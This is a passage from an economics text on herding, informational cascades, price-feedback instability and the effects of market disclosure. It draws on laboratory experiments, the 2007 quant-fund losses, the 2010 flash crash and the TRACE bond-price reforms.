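Now suppose that Ana and Ben first see a public signal that is right only 51 per cent of the time. If it is unfavourable and Ana's private signal is middling, her expected value is 0.550, so she refuses. Ben can no longer tell from her refusal whether her private signal was low or middling. If his own is middling, he refuses too, although two middling signals and the unfavourable public one would together imply a value of about 0.61. His expected profit falls to 0.0311, more than a quarter less than without the public signal.

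The public signal tells Ben almost nothing directly, and it makes Ana's choice less informative. Unlike the harm in Morris and Shin's game, this harm does not come from a wish to match others. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that health authorities should not necessarily rush to publish sketchy findings, but that publishing compelling evidence, such as that on smoking, is likely to benefit everyone.

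### When prices adjust

Carol adopted because the cost stayed the same after Ana and Ben adopted. In a market, their purchases would have raised the price. Avery and Zemsky examined the effect of this price increase in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (1998).

Suppose a share is worth either 0 or 100, and a dealer always sets the price equal to its expected value given all past trades. If each trader's signal is right 70 per cent of the time, the price starts at 50 and rises to 70 after one purchase and to about 84 after two. If Carol then has a bad signal, she still values the share at 70, but she now sells because the price is higher. The price already reflects everything the past trades reveal, so whether she thinks it too high or too low depends only on her own signal. Every trade therefore reveals the trader's signal, and no cascade can start.

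This argument assumes that only the value of the share is in doubt. Avery and Zemsky showed that herding can return if the dealer also does not know whether there has been any news. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that news has moved a share from 50 to either 0 or 100. If it has, all traders know this, and each has a signal of the direction that is right 70 per cent of the time. If it has not, traders buy or sell at random. After two purchases, the dealer's estimate rises only to 58, because the purchases were probably random, and the dealer offers the next share at about 63. A trader who knows that there is news, but whose own signal points to 0, values the share at 70, so she buys despite her signal.

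In Avery and Zemsky's analysis, this herding need not distort the price much, because the dealer allows for it when interpreting trades. But herding can cause serious mispricing if the quality of traders' information is also uncertain. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that herds can survive both observable prices and a continuous range of investments if investors choose when to act instead of moving in a fixed order.

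### Laboratory markets

In an experiment, researchers know each trader's private signal, so they can see whether the trader ignores it. For *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, Cipriani and Guarino (2005) recruited 216 students in New York and London. In each round, 12 of them traded one after another in a share worth 0 or 100. Before trading, each drew a chip from a bag in which 70 per cent of the chips had the colour that indicated the true value.

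The table covers the cases in which purchases had outnumbered sales by at least two and the trader had a bad signal, or the reverse.

| Condition | Cases | Followed the crowd against own signal | Did not trade | Followed own signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price fixed at 50 | 58 | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| Price adjusted by formula | 66 | 12% | 42% | 46% |
| Price adjusted by formula, past trades hidden | 70 | 24% | 33% | 43% |
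| Price set by two participants | 58 | 21% | 34% | 45% |

A flexible price greatly reduced herding, as the theory predicts. Some of the remaining 12 per cent may not have been imitation, because students traded against their signals almost as often (10 per cent) when purchases and sales were equal. Hiding past trades did not reduce trading against signals, though students could still infer from a high price that others had bought.

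More students refused to trade than the theory predicted. When a formula adjusted the price, they refused more often as the price approached 0 or 100, where a mistake could cost them most. Others traded against the trend. Students whose signals agreed with past trades went against both in 19 per cent of cases, but never when the price was fixed. Cipriani and Guarino calculate that this contrarian trading could make sense at extreme prices if earlier students had made mistakes, whereas herding could not. Herding magnifies the effect of early trades, while contrarian trading pulls the price back towards the middle. On average, the final price was 12 points from where it would have been if everyone had followed their signals.

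In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals* (2008), the same two economists recruited people who worked in finance and added a condition in which participants did not know whether there was any news. They asked participants what they would do for each signal they might receive, and researchers have since reused this design with language models as traders. The professionals rarely herded when they were uncertain only about the asset's value. When they were also uncertain whether there was any news, they herded more, though less than theory predicts, and contrarian trading disappeared.

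### Estimates from stock trades

Real trading records do not include private signals, so Cipriani and Guarino (2012), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, tried to infer herding from the order in which trades arrived. They fitted a model with uncertain news to 252 days of 1995 trading in Ashland Inc., a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

The order of trades matters because ten early purchases may lead later traders to ignore bad signals, while ten purchases scattered among sales may not. The model estimates how likely news is, how many traders know about it and how accurate their signals are. It then calculates how bad a signal would have to be, at each point in the day, to stop an informed trader from buying. If a slightly bad signal would not stop her, some herding is possible.

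The estimates imply that private news arrived on 28 per cent of days. On those days, 42 per cent of traders were informed, but their signals were wrong 39 per cent of the time. At least some informed traders could have herded by buying in 30 per cent of trading periods, and by selling in 37 per cent.

The share of traders affected was much smaller. On days with news, an average of 2 per cent of informed traders with bad signals would have bought anyway, and 4 per cent of those with good signals would have sold. Herding was concentrated on certain days, with daily averages of up to 11 per cent for buying and 29 per cent for selling.

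Cipriani and Guarino then simulated prices with and without herding. On average, the two sets of prices differed by 4 per cent of the share's expected value, and by 10 per cent on days with news. These figures are difficult to apply to the actual share, whose price had a daily standard deviation of only about 1 per cent. The fitted model uses the sequence of trades and does not estimate how far news moves the share's value, so the size of the simulated differences must depend on an assumption about the effect of news. The evidence that herding occurs on some days therefore seems stronger than the evidence about how much it distorts prices.

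### When too many people copy

Imitation can go wrong even when people act in no fixed order and don't see everyone else's choices. Curty and Marsili (2005), in *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game*, study a population forecasting an event with two possible outcomes. Each agent either pays for private information, which is right with probability p, or copies the majority view among K other agents chosen at random. Copiers start with random guesses and keep updating them until nobody changes their forecast.

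If η is the share of copiers and q is the share of them who are right, a randomly chosen agent is right with probability

π = (1 − η)p + ηq

A copier is right if most of the K agents she consults are right, so q must also equal the probability that most of K agents are right when each is right with probability π.

In Curty and Marsili's example, p = 0.55 and K = 11. When almost nobody copies, a copier is right about 63 per cent of the time, because she combines 11 independent opinions. As copying becomes more common, copiers at first do even better, because they can also learn from well-informed copiers.

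When the share of agents who copy others exceeds a critical level, the equations have two stable solutions. If 80 per cent of agents copy, either nearly all the copiers end up right or nearly all end up wrong. They end up wrong if fewer than about 48 per cent of their initial guesses are right. In a population of 1,000, the chance of this is about 9 per cent by Curty and Marsili's approximation.

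Copiers are still right about 91 per cent of the time on average, so others have reason to stop gathering information and copy too. Agents keep switching until copying is no more accurate than private information. By then only about 25 of the 1,000 agents still gather information, and nearly the whole population is wrong 45 per cent of the time, as often as a single informed agent. Consulting more agents does not help at this stage, because nearly all of them give the same answer.

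The model does not let agents both use private information and copy others, which probably makes the failure more extreme. People who are unusually good at forecasting keep gathering information, and the population does better when there are more of them.

Curty and Marsili compare a version of the model with continuous forecasts to a survey of company earnings forecasts from 1987 to 2004. In both the model and the survey, forecasts were five to ten times closer to one another than to the actual result. They regard this as support for herding, but analysts who all relied on the same misleading company statement could produce the same pattern without copying anyone.

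### Telling imitation from a common response

Agents who respond to the same published signal may still use their private information, as they do in the beauty-contest game. In a cascade, private information has no effect on later actions. An error in a published signal also reaches everyone at once, whereas a cascade spreads the errors of the few agents who happened to choose first.

The clearest way to distinguish imitation from a response to a common signal is to change what agents can see. If their choices remain equally similar when they cannot observe one another, the cause is probably a common signal, but if the similarity disappears, the cause is probably imitation. A researcher can also change the order in which the same people choose, which should change the outcome of a cascade but not a common response to a fixed signal.

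Even in the laboratory, a run of identical choices does not prove that people have stopped using their signals, because those signals may all favour the same choice or be too weak to change anyone's mind. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) therefore asked participants about their beliefs as well as recording their choices. This helped them distinguish a herd, in which a strong enough contrary signal would still change someone's choice, from a cascade, in which no signal would.

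Researchers using market data have only indirect evidence of imitation, and the order of trades is more useful than records of which funds bought the same shares. In Cipriani and Guarino's model, a public announcement changes the valuations of dealers and traders by the same amount, so it moves the price without making purchases more likely than sales, whereas imitation makes a purchase more likely after other purchases. On days with good news about Ashland, sales made up 27 per cent of all decisions, but 39 per cent in periods when the model implied herding by sellers. Uninformed orders that arrive in bunches could also cause runs of purchases or sales, but Cipriani and Guarino's estimate of herding did not fall when they allowed for this. A remaining weakness is that real traders and dealers may interpret the same announcement differently.

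Another clue is how a long-established pattern responds to minor news. If people conform because they gain from matching others, the pattern usually becomes harder to change as more of them join, whereas a cascade stays fragile because later choices add no information. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where the share of 84 growers using a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent by 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, but the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The rapid reversal is consistent with a fragile cascade, but the villagers could also have reached that opinion separately after eating the same corn. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would need to know what each grower thought of the taste before learning what the neighbours had planted.

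## When the price itself is the shared signal

A price that adjusts to past trades can stop a cascade from starting, as Avery and Zemsky showed. But everyone in the market sees that price, and their reactions to it help set the next one. If many agents make the same mistake, their trades can move the price, and they can then take that move for new information.

### How an error travels round the loop

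Suppose agents forecast the price for period t and act on their forecasts before they learn what it is. A simple model of the result is

p(t) = p* + b[ē(t) − p*] + ε(t)

where p* is the fundamental price, ē(t) is the average forecast and ε(t) is a small random shock. The slope b is the amount by which the price rises when the average forecast rises by 1. In a share market it is positive, because traders who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up. In a market for a crop it is negative, because farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price.

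If all agents expect the last price to repeat, the deviation from p* in each period is b times the deviation in the previous period. The table starts with a price 10 above the fundamental and adds no further shocks.

| Slope b | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| −0.95 | −9.5 | 9.0 | −8.6 | 8.1 |
| 1.2 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
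| −1.5 | −15.0 | 22.5 | −33.8 | 50.6 |

The error dies out if b is between −1 and 1 and grows if b is outside that range. If b is negative, the error also changes direction every period.

If agents respond more slowly, correcting only a share s of their last forecast error, the average forecast's deviation from p* changes by a factor of 1 − s(1 − b) each period. With b = −1.5, full correction makes the deviation grow by half each period, but correcting half the error gives a factor of −0.25, and the market settles quickly. Slower responses don't help when feedback is positive. With b = 0.95, correcting half the error raises the factor from 0.95 to 0.975, so the deviation lasts about twice as long. If b is above 1, the deviation grows however slowly agents respond.

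Delay lowers the speed at which agents can safely respond. With b = −0.95 and s = 0.6, the factor is −0.17 and a mistake almost disappears in one period. Now suppose that agents learn of each forecast error one period late. If x(t) is the distance of the average forecast from p*, then

x(t) = x(t − 1) − s(1 − b)x(t − 2)

With the delay, this is stable only if s(1 − b) is below 1, rather than below 2. In the example s(1 − b) is 1.17, so the forecasts move in waves about six periods long, which grow by about 8 per cent per period. The agents keep correcting a mistake they have already corrected, like the drivers with an out-of-date traffic app.

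The sign of b also affects the form the instability takes. If agents expect the last price to repeat and small shocks keep arriving, slopes of 0.95 and −0.95 spread prices equally widely around the fundamental, with a variance about ten times that of the shocks. But the variance of price changes is about the same as that of the shocks when the slope is 0.95, and 40 times as large when it is −0.95. With positive feedback, a price can therefore drift far from its fundamental without looking volatile from one period to the next.

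### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

People may learn to forecast better than this. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, tested both kinds of feedback on 78 people, mostly students in Amsterdam, and later published the experiment as *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). They ran six markets with negative feedback and seven with positive, each with six participants. For 50 periods, participants forecast the next price and earned more the closer they came. They saw all past prices and their own forecasts, but not other people's forecasts or the formula that turned everyone's forecasts into a price. The slope was −20/21 (about −0.95) with negative feedback and +20/21 with positive, and the fundamental price was 60 in both.

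With negative feedback, prices fluctuated widely at first, but most markets had settled close to 60 before the tenth period. With positive feedback, participants' forecasts converged almost immediately, but the price moved slowly around 60 and only occasionally came very close to it. Most participants were forecasting within 5 per cent of the market price by the fourth period under positive feedback, but not until the eighth under negative feedback.

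Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, describes a positive-feedback market in which six participants agreed on a price of around 30 within two or three periods. They had little reason to change their minds, because the formula gives a price of about 31.4 when all six forecast 30, so everyone is nearly right. With negative feedback, the same forecasts would be far too low, because the price would be 88.6.

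Participants made similar errors even though they could not see one another's forecasts. Heemeijer and colleagues divided the squared forecast errors into a part due to disagreement within a group and a part that the whole group shared. After the first few periods, and leaving out obvious slips, the shared part averaged more than 60 per cent in both treatments. John Muth, who introduced the theory of rational expectations in 1961, had argued that differences between individual forecasts hardly affect the total unless the errors are strongly correlated. The errors in this experiment were strongly correlated, probably because participants were responding to the same price history. Under negative feedback the shared errors were small, so they had little effect.

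Occasional mistakes by individuals also had different consequences in the two treatments. In both, each unit of error in one forecast immediately moved the price by about 0.16. The price soon returned to 60 with negative feedback, but with positive feedback the other participants sometimes followed the disturbed price, and the oscillations grew.

Positive feedback also delays the response to real news. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) summarises a 2012 experiment by Bao and colleagues, again with markets of six, in which the fundamental price fell from 56 to 41 after 20 periods. Prices adjusted quickly under negative feedback, but under positive feedback they reacted too little at first and too much later.

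### How strong the feedback has to be

Guesses can still converge under positive feedback. In number-guessing games, players try to guess a fixed fraction of the average guess, often two thirds, which gives a slope of 0.67. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games*, note that players usually get close to the equilibrium within four or five rounds. They ran new experiments to find out why forecasting markets behave so differently, and concluded that the strength of the feedback was essential. If each forecast repeats the last price, an error halves in less than two periods at a slope of 0.67 but takes about 14 periods at a slope of 20/21.

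*When Speculators Meet Constructors* (Bao and Hommes, 2015) varied the slope by adding builders to a housing market. Investors who expect a higher price buy more houses, while builders who expect one build more, which lowers the price. The fundamental price was 60 in every treatment. The table shows how far prices were from it on average, as a percentage of 60.

| Slope | Markets | People per market | Mean deviation | Median deviation | Markets that converged |
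|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (no builders) | 4 | 6 | 87% | 45% | 0 |
| 0.86 | 5 | 10 | 21% | 23% | 0 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 10 | 5% | 5% | 6 |

One market without builders accounts for much of the 87 per cent. Its price reached about 800, roughly 13 times the fundamental. The difference between the first two treatments was not statistically significant, but prices in the markets with a slope of 0.71 were significantly closer to the fundamental than those in either of the other treatments. They took 27 to 42 periods to settle.

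Investors and builders made similar forecasts, but a forecast that led investors to buy houses led builders to supply more of them. The builders therefore steadied the market by responding differently, not by being wiser or better informed. In this respect they resemble the anticrowd in the minority game.

A trend-following rule helps explain why a modest change in slope mattered so much. Suppose participants forecast the price by adding g times its latest change to the latest price. If the slope b is between 0 and 1, errors then die out only if bg is less than 1. Bao and Hommes used g = 1.3 to represent strong trend followers. At that value, the slope must be below 0.77 for errors to die out, and only the third treatment meets that condition. The rule doesn't explain everything, because in the middle treatment it fitted only about half the participants, and their median g of 0.52 would have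 let prices settle.

The feedback also affects which rules people keep. Hommes describes a model in which participants switch to whichever simple rule has recently forecast best. When feedback is positive, a trend follower's forecast helps continue the trend, so the rule succeeds and attracts more users. When feedback is negative, the price moves against the forecast and people abandon the rule. In the linear model with a slope of −0.95, errors would grow if everyone used a g above about 0.03, but trend followers would make such large mistakes that few would keep using the rule.

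Larger groups do not necessarily make prices more stable. In *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (2020), Bao, Hennequin and colleagues studied markets of 21 to 32 people. Large bubbles appeared in six of the seven markets, and sooner than in smaller groups. Averaging more forecasts did not remove the errors, because participants followed the same trends.

In most of these experiments a computer turned participants' forecasts into trades. In *Bubble Formation and (In)efficient Markets in Learning-to-forecast and Optimise Experiments*, Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz found that prices were further from the fundamental value when participants chose how much to buy or sell themselves, whether or not they also made a forecast, and some bubbles reached three times that value.

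Real housing markets fit the pattern less closely. Bao and Hommes point out that New York, where housing supply responds little to prices, and Las Vegas, where it responds strongly, both had large booms and busts in the 2000s. Builders may construct too many houses during a boom and make the bust worse. The laboratory market does not include this effect, because houses from one period do not remain for sale in the next.

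### Electricity prices and automatic demand

Electricity companies can use prices to move flexible demand, such as washing and heating, to times when power is plentiful. This should steady the system, but if every device receives the new price at once, the total response may be too large.

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models an operator who does not know how consumers will respond to a price. At the start of each interval, typically five minutes, the operator assumes that demand will be the same as in the last interval and announces a price equal to the cost of producing one more unit at that level. Consumers respond to a low price by using more, so the operator sets a high price for the next interval, and demand then falls.

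The outcome depends on two elasticities, the percentage changes in demand and in supply that follow a 1 per cent change in price. Suppose the elasticity of supply is 0.5 and that of demand is 0.2 in size. A price 10 per cent too high reduces demand by 2 per cent. Producers supply 2 per cent less only if the price is 4 per cent lower, so the next price is 4 per cent too low and the one after that 1.6 per cent too high. If the elasticity of demand is 0.6 instead, the next price is about 12 per cent too low and the one after that about 14 per cent too high. The ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity therefore plays the same role as the size of a negative slope b.

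Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if θ, the largest value of this ratio at any price, is below 1. They measure volatility by the average proportional change from one interval to the next and show that it cannot exceed C/(1 − θ), where C depends on the size of the disturbances. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes this ceiling five times as high, though actual volatility can be lower. Some markets with a ratio above 1 are also stable, which they show using a more general measure of elasticity.

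They also simulated a day of trading with prices that changed every five minutes and compared it with a day on which consumers did not respond to prices. In one case, where little demand was fixed regardless of price, real-time pricing made prices 51 times as volatile. In another, with a different cost function and much more fixed demand, it made demand 2.3 times as volatile.

Giving the operator a longer demand record did not solve the problem. In simulations, forecasts based on a weighted sum of past demand could not stabilise the market from every starting point once θ was above about 1.05, although they could correct small disturbances at higher values of θ. Exposing only a small part of the population to real-time prices had little destabilising effect, because the remaining demand did not respond to those prices.

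The model does not include unexpected changes in wind or solar output. Roozbehani and colleagues accept that responsive demand may be useful when supply is volatile. They also cite Borenstein and colleagues, who concluded that real-time pricing was the best of several schemes for reducing peak demand. These benefits are compatible with the instability, since prices can move demand away from the evening peak and still cause swings within the hour.

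Large peaks in demand can occur even if demand does not affect the next price. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated a million consumers who all saw the same randomly varying price. Each consumer had a maximum acceptable price and used one unit of electricity whenever the actual price was at or below it. This maximum then fell, because the consumer's need had been met. While the consumer waited, the maximum rose with a probability of one in a thousand per step.

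Average demand was 979 units per step, but demand sometimes exceeded 100 times that figure, meaning that about a tenth of the population used power at the same moment. If consumers had acted independently, demand would usually have stayed within about 60 units of the average. The price was below half its average only 0.14 per cent of the time, but 16 per cent of all consumption took place then. The consumers benefited individually, paying about 35 per cent less than the average price.

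The peaks remained when Krause and colleagues made the price variation less than a third as large, because consumers adapted the prices they would accept to the new range. A second low price soon after the first attracted less demand, since many people had already met their needs.

Krause and colleagues set the price series in advance, so a surge in demand could not raise the price and limit itself. In the model by Roozbehani and colleagues, demand does affect the price, but one interval late. Neither study measured demand from real chargers, heaters or timers. They give reasons to expect synchronised peaks when many devices follow the same price, but they do not estimate how large those peaks would be on an actual grid.

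### Selling because the price has fallen

Demand for electricity normally falls when its price rises. Some investors do the opposite and sell shares when the price falls, because their own rules or their lenders require it. If many investors have similar rules, a falling price prompts them all to sell at once.

Suppose 20 funds each hold $100 million of the same shares, bought with $25 million of their own money and $75 million of debt. Each fund has a rule that its holdings must not exceed four times its own capital. The price then falls by 2 per cent:

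1. Each holding is now worth $98 million. The debt is still $75 million, so the fund's capital is $23 million.
2. The limit is four times $23 million, or $92 million, so the fund has to sell $6 million of shares.
3. Together, the 20 funds sell $120 million. If every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent, the price falls by another 1.2 per cent.

This second fall reduces the funds' capital again, so they have to sell about $66 million more. Each further fall is smaller, and the price ends up about 4.5 per cent below where it started. More than half of that fall comes from the rule rather than the original news.

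At a leverage of L, a fund must sell L − 1 times its loss. The first round of sales therefore turns a fall of 2 per cent into a further fall of

2% × number of funds × (L − 1) × effect of one fund's holding on the price

Here, selling one whole holding lowers the price by 1 per cent, so the multiplier with 20 funds is 20 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.6. With one fund it would be 0.03, so the fund's manager might think the rule harmless. With 40 funds it is 1.2, and the second fall is larger than the first. A fund with no debt does not have to sell under this rule.

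Limits based on measured volatility can have the same effect. Suppose a fund keeps its expected daily losses constant by holding shares in inverse proportion to volatility. If the standard deviation of daily price changes rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent, the fund must sell a fifth of its shares. Twenty such funds with $100 million each would sell $400 million, enough to lower the price by 4 per cent in the example above. That fall would raise measured volatility further. A sudden price increase could also start the process, because measured volatility does not depend on the direction of price changes.

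The funds in these examples apply similar rules to the same price record, so a limit that is sensible for a single fund contributes to the losses of the others. This happens even if no fund imitates another or knows that the others exist.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Hedge funds that chose shares by computer had record losses between 6 and 9 August 2007. Many were "market-neutral", meaning they bought some shares and bet against others so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. According to press reports at the time, a fund managed by Highbridge was down 18 per cent for the month by 8 August, Tykhe Capital's largest fund lost about 20 per cent, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week.

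Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggested that at least one large fund had quickly closed a market-neutral portfolio, probably because its lender demanded more collateral or its managers wanted to reduce risk. To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back those it has bet against. This moves both sets of prices against any fund with similar positions. Those funds would then have lost money, reached their own limits and closed positions too. The strategies recovered strongly on 10 August, which fits temporary selling pressure better than bad news about the companies.

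In a later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, the two researchers returned to the episode with records of about 805 million trades. They simulated portfolios of shares chosen by well-known measures, such as a company's accounting value relative to its share price or its recent earnings growth. Portfolios that favoured cheap shares had been losing money steadily since July, while those based on momentum had gained. The researchers identified two bursts of selling, one on the morning of 1 August and another from the market's opening on 6 August until about one o'clock. Both began among shares in financial companies.

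Khandani and Lo also simulated a trader who buys shares that have just fallen and sells those that have just risen, a simple way of supplying liquidity to people who need to trade quickly. This strategy normally made money but lost heavily in the week of 6 August, and it did better the longer the trader could hold the positions. They infer that firms which usually absorb temporary selling withdrew from 8 August. In terms of the example above, each sale would then have had a larger effect on the price, and the multiplier would have risen when the funds were most vulnerable to it.

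Investment banks writing at the time also blamed simultaneous cuts in borrowing. Matthew Rothman wrote in a report that risk models had understated the danger because they did not allow for quantitative funds becoming an asset class of their own. Past prices could show how risky the shares had been, but not how many other funds would sell them for the same reason.

The evidence that the funds held similar portfolios is indirect, because Khandani and Lo did not have data on their positions. They call their hypotheses "speculative, tentative". The funds may have held portfolios like that of a simulated strategy that lost money at the same time, but the matching losses do not prove it. In 2007 Khandani and Lo thought that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but they later doubted this because even those directly involved may have seen only their own part.

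### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Investigators had much better data on the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share and futures prices fell sharply and recovered much of the loss within the hour. They looked most closely at the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the E-mini price began the hour at about 1,142, fell as low as 1,056 and ended it at about 1,113.

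In September, staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their findings (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). They attributed much of the selling pressure to one large investor, who began to sell 75,000 contracts at 2.32 p.m. in an already nervous market. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the investor's algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sales went through.

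The algorithm therefore reacted to a public signal that other traders' responses could change. If the market trades 50,000 contracts in one minute, such an algorithm sells 4,500 in the next. If short-term traders then double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it sells 9,000, although no new long-term buyers have arrived. High volume usually makes a large sale easier, but in this case the sale itself caused some of the volume.

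High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within very short periods, were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. to reduce their holdings. The price fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes. Their sales look like a common response to risk, since the firms all had unwanted contracts while the price was falling. But 2,000 contracts is a small number compared with the original order.

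In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) examined every regular E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six categories. According to a slide presentation of the study, only 16 were high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile.

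The inquiry found one unusually large seller and a group of automated traders whose reactions added to the fall. It did not find that many funds with the same strategy had started the crash together, which is what Khandani and Lo suspect happened in August 2007. The seller's importance is still open to dispute. Its order for 75,000 contracts was less than 5 per cent of the roughly 1.6 million that traded during the hour, and CME Group maintained that its markets had functioned properly.

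## What greater disclosure has done in real markets

The two main theoretical risks of disclosure are that agents may rely on public information more than its accuracy warrants, and that they may stop gathering their own. Researchers test for these effects by studying cases where private figures became public. The American corporate bond market is one of the clearest.

### Publishing the prices of bond trades

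Until 2002, someone who wanted to sell an American corporate bond usually had to ask several dealers for quotes, because few people outside a trade learned its price. In July of that year the securities industry's regulator, now called FINRA, began to collect the price and size of every trade through its TRACE system. At first it published trades only in the largest and safest bonds and in about 50 riskier ones. It added nearly all the rest in stages by February 2005. Years later it released the records it had held back, which let researchers compare the same bonds before and after their prices became public.

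*The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) compared the 90 days before each stage with the 90 days after it. It then subtracted the change in bonds whose status stayed the same from the change in the newly published bonds. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a rise in interest rates. The table takes price dispersion from the 2013 version, and costs and trades from a 2019 revision that used better data. It omits the first stage because there are no earlier TRACE records.

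| Stage | Bonds added | Price dispersion within a day | Cost of a round trip | Number of trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Medium-sized issues with high ratings | −7.3% | −17.7% | no significant change |
| October 2004 | Most remaining bonds | −6.5% | no significant change | no significant change |
| February 2005 | Mainly risky, rarely traded bonds | −24.7% | −22.9% | −71.1% |
| All three | | −8.5% | −18.5% | −11.7% |

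Price dispersion here is the standard deviation of one bond's trade prices on one day. In a round trip, a dealer buys a bond and resells the same quantity within a week, and the round-trip cost is the dealer's margin. Asquith and colleagues estimate that smaller margins reduced total trading costs by about $605 million a year.

The falls in dispersion and in costs are partly the same finding. Suppose a bond is worth 100 all day, and dealers buy it at 99 and sell it at 101. Its recorded prices vary although its value does not, and if the dealers halve their margin, the standard deviation of those prices halves too. The falls are good evidence that public prices helped customers bargain, but they do not show whether bond prices moved less from one week to the next, which is the kind of volatility that overreliance on a public signal would affect.

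Earlier studies also found lower costs. Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, estimated that the first stage cut trading costs by about 50 per cent for bonds whose trades were published and by 20 per cent for bonds whose trades remained unpublished. Customers could probably use the published price of one bond to judge a quote for a similar bond in the unpublished group. If so, comparisons between the two groups understate the full effect.

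In April 2003 the regulator also ran a controlled test on 120 bonds of medium credit quality. Asquith and colleagues report that Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri matched the 90 most active of these with similar bonds whose trades stayed unpublished. Trading costs fell in the active bonds, except on the smallest trades, but did not fall in the 30 bonds that rarely traded.

Dealers had warned that publication would make risky bonds harder to trade, and the evidence from the last stage is mixed. The number of trades fell by 71 per cent, almost entirely because there were fewer trades below $100,000, the small private orders that supporters of TRACE had expected to increase. But total volume did not change significantly, and the fall in the number of trades was no longer significant once the researchers removed the very large first-stage bonds from the comparison group. The 2013 version reported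 a 41 per cent fall in volume relative to the size of the issue. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market-Making* (Lewis and Schwert, 2021) compared bonds with the same current rating traded by the same dealer in the same month, and found that volume rose.

The comparison group matters this much because the regulator assigned bonds to stages by size and credit rating, not at random. Most of the risky bonds entered last, when the only published bonds available for comparison were much safer. The fall in trading costs hardly depends on the choice of comparison group, so it is the more reliable result.

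### Faster prices and less research

Publishing trades also helped dealers react sooner. Lewis and Schwert studied days on which customers sold dealers much more of a bond than they bought. Before trades were published, such a bond tended to lose value over the following week, which suggests that some sellers knew something the dealers did not. Publication more than halved this effect, because dealers could see one another's trades and lower their own prices earlier.

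Dealers' profits per bond fell by about 24 per cent, but their risk also fell. Lewis and Schwert measured risk by how closely the profit on one bond moved with the profit on the dealer's whole portfolio, and this relationship weakened by about 25 per cent. They think dealers shared risk better by trading with more partners. The measure concerns each dealer's own portfolio, so it does not show whether different dealers' losses became more alike.

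A disadvantage of faster price adjustment is that it gives investors less reason to study companies. An investor who has studied a company earns less if dealers adjust their prices after her first few trades. To look for this effect, Lewis and Schwert tested how well a bond's credit spread, the extra yield that investors demand for the risk of default, predicted whether the company would default within two years. They used bonds rated BBB+ or lower between July 2003 and January 2005, when the trades of some were public and those of others were not.

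At first, spreads explained about 10 per cent of the variation in defaults in both groups, beyond what ratings, size and maturity explained. From early 2004, the spreads of unpublished bonds predicted default better than those of published bonds, with an average gap of 6.6 percentage points. The gap disappeared when Lewis and Schwert replaced each bond's current spread with its earliest one, so a permanent difference between the groups is an unlikely cause. However, the 19 months of data provide less evidence than they appear to, because each monthly test looks two years ahead and the same defaults are counted many times.

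The result supports the prediction that public information displaces private research, but the mechanism is different. In the beauty-contest models, agents do less research because they rely on the public signal, whereas in the bond market, the public record of trades reveals part of what a well-informed investor has learned before she can profit from it. Lewis and Schwert also cite Chen and Lu, who found that bond analysts published fewer reports after TRACE began. Prices can therefore respond more quickly to the information investors have, even as investors collect less information.

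### More open central banks

Central banks have become much more open over the past few decades, and many now announce a numerical inflation target and publish forecasts. In *The role of central bank transparency for guiding private sector forecasts*, Eijffinger, Ehrmann and Fratzscher studied 12 advanced economies and found that such steps considerably reduced disagreement among professional forecasters, though each further step had a smaller effect.

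Forecasters who agree more may share a larger error. As the beauty-contest game showed, an imprecise public signal can bring individual choices closer together while moving their average further from the fundamental. To test the warning about overreliance, researchers therefore need to measure how accurate the forecasts are or how much the market moves, not only how much forecasters disagree.

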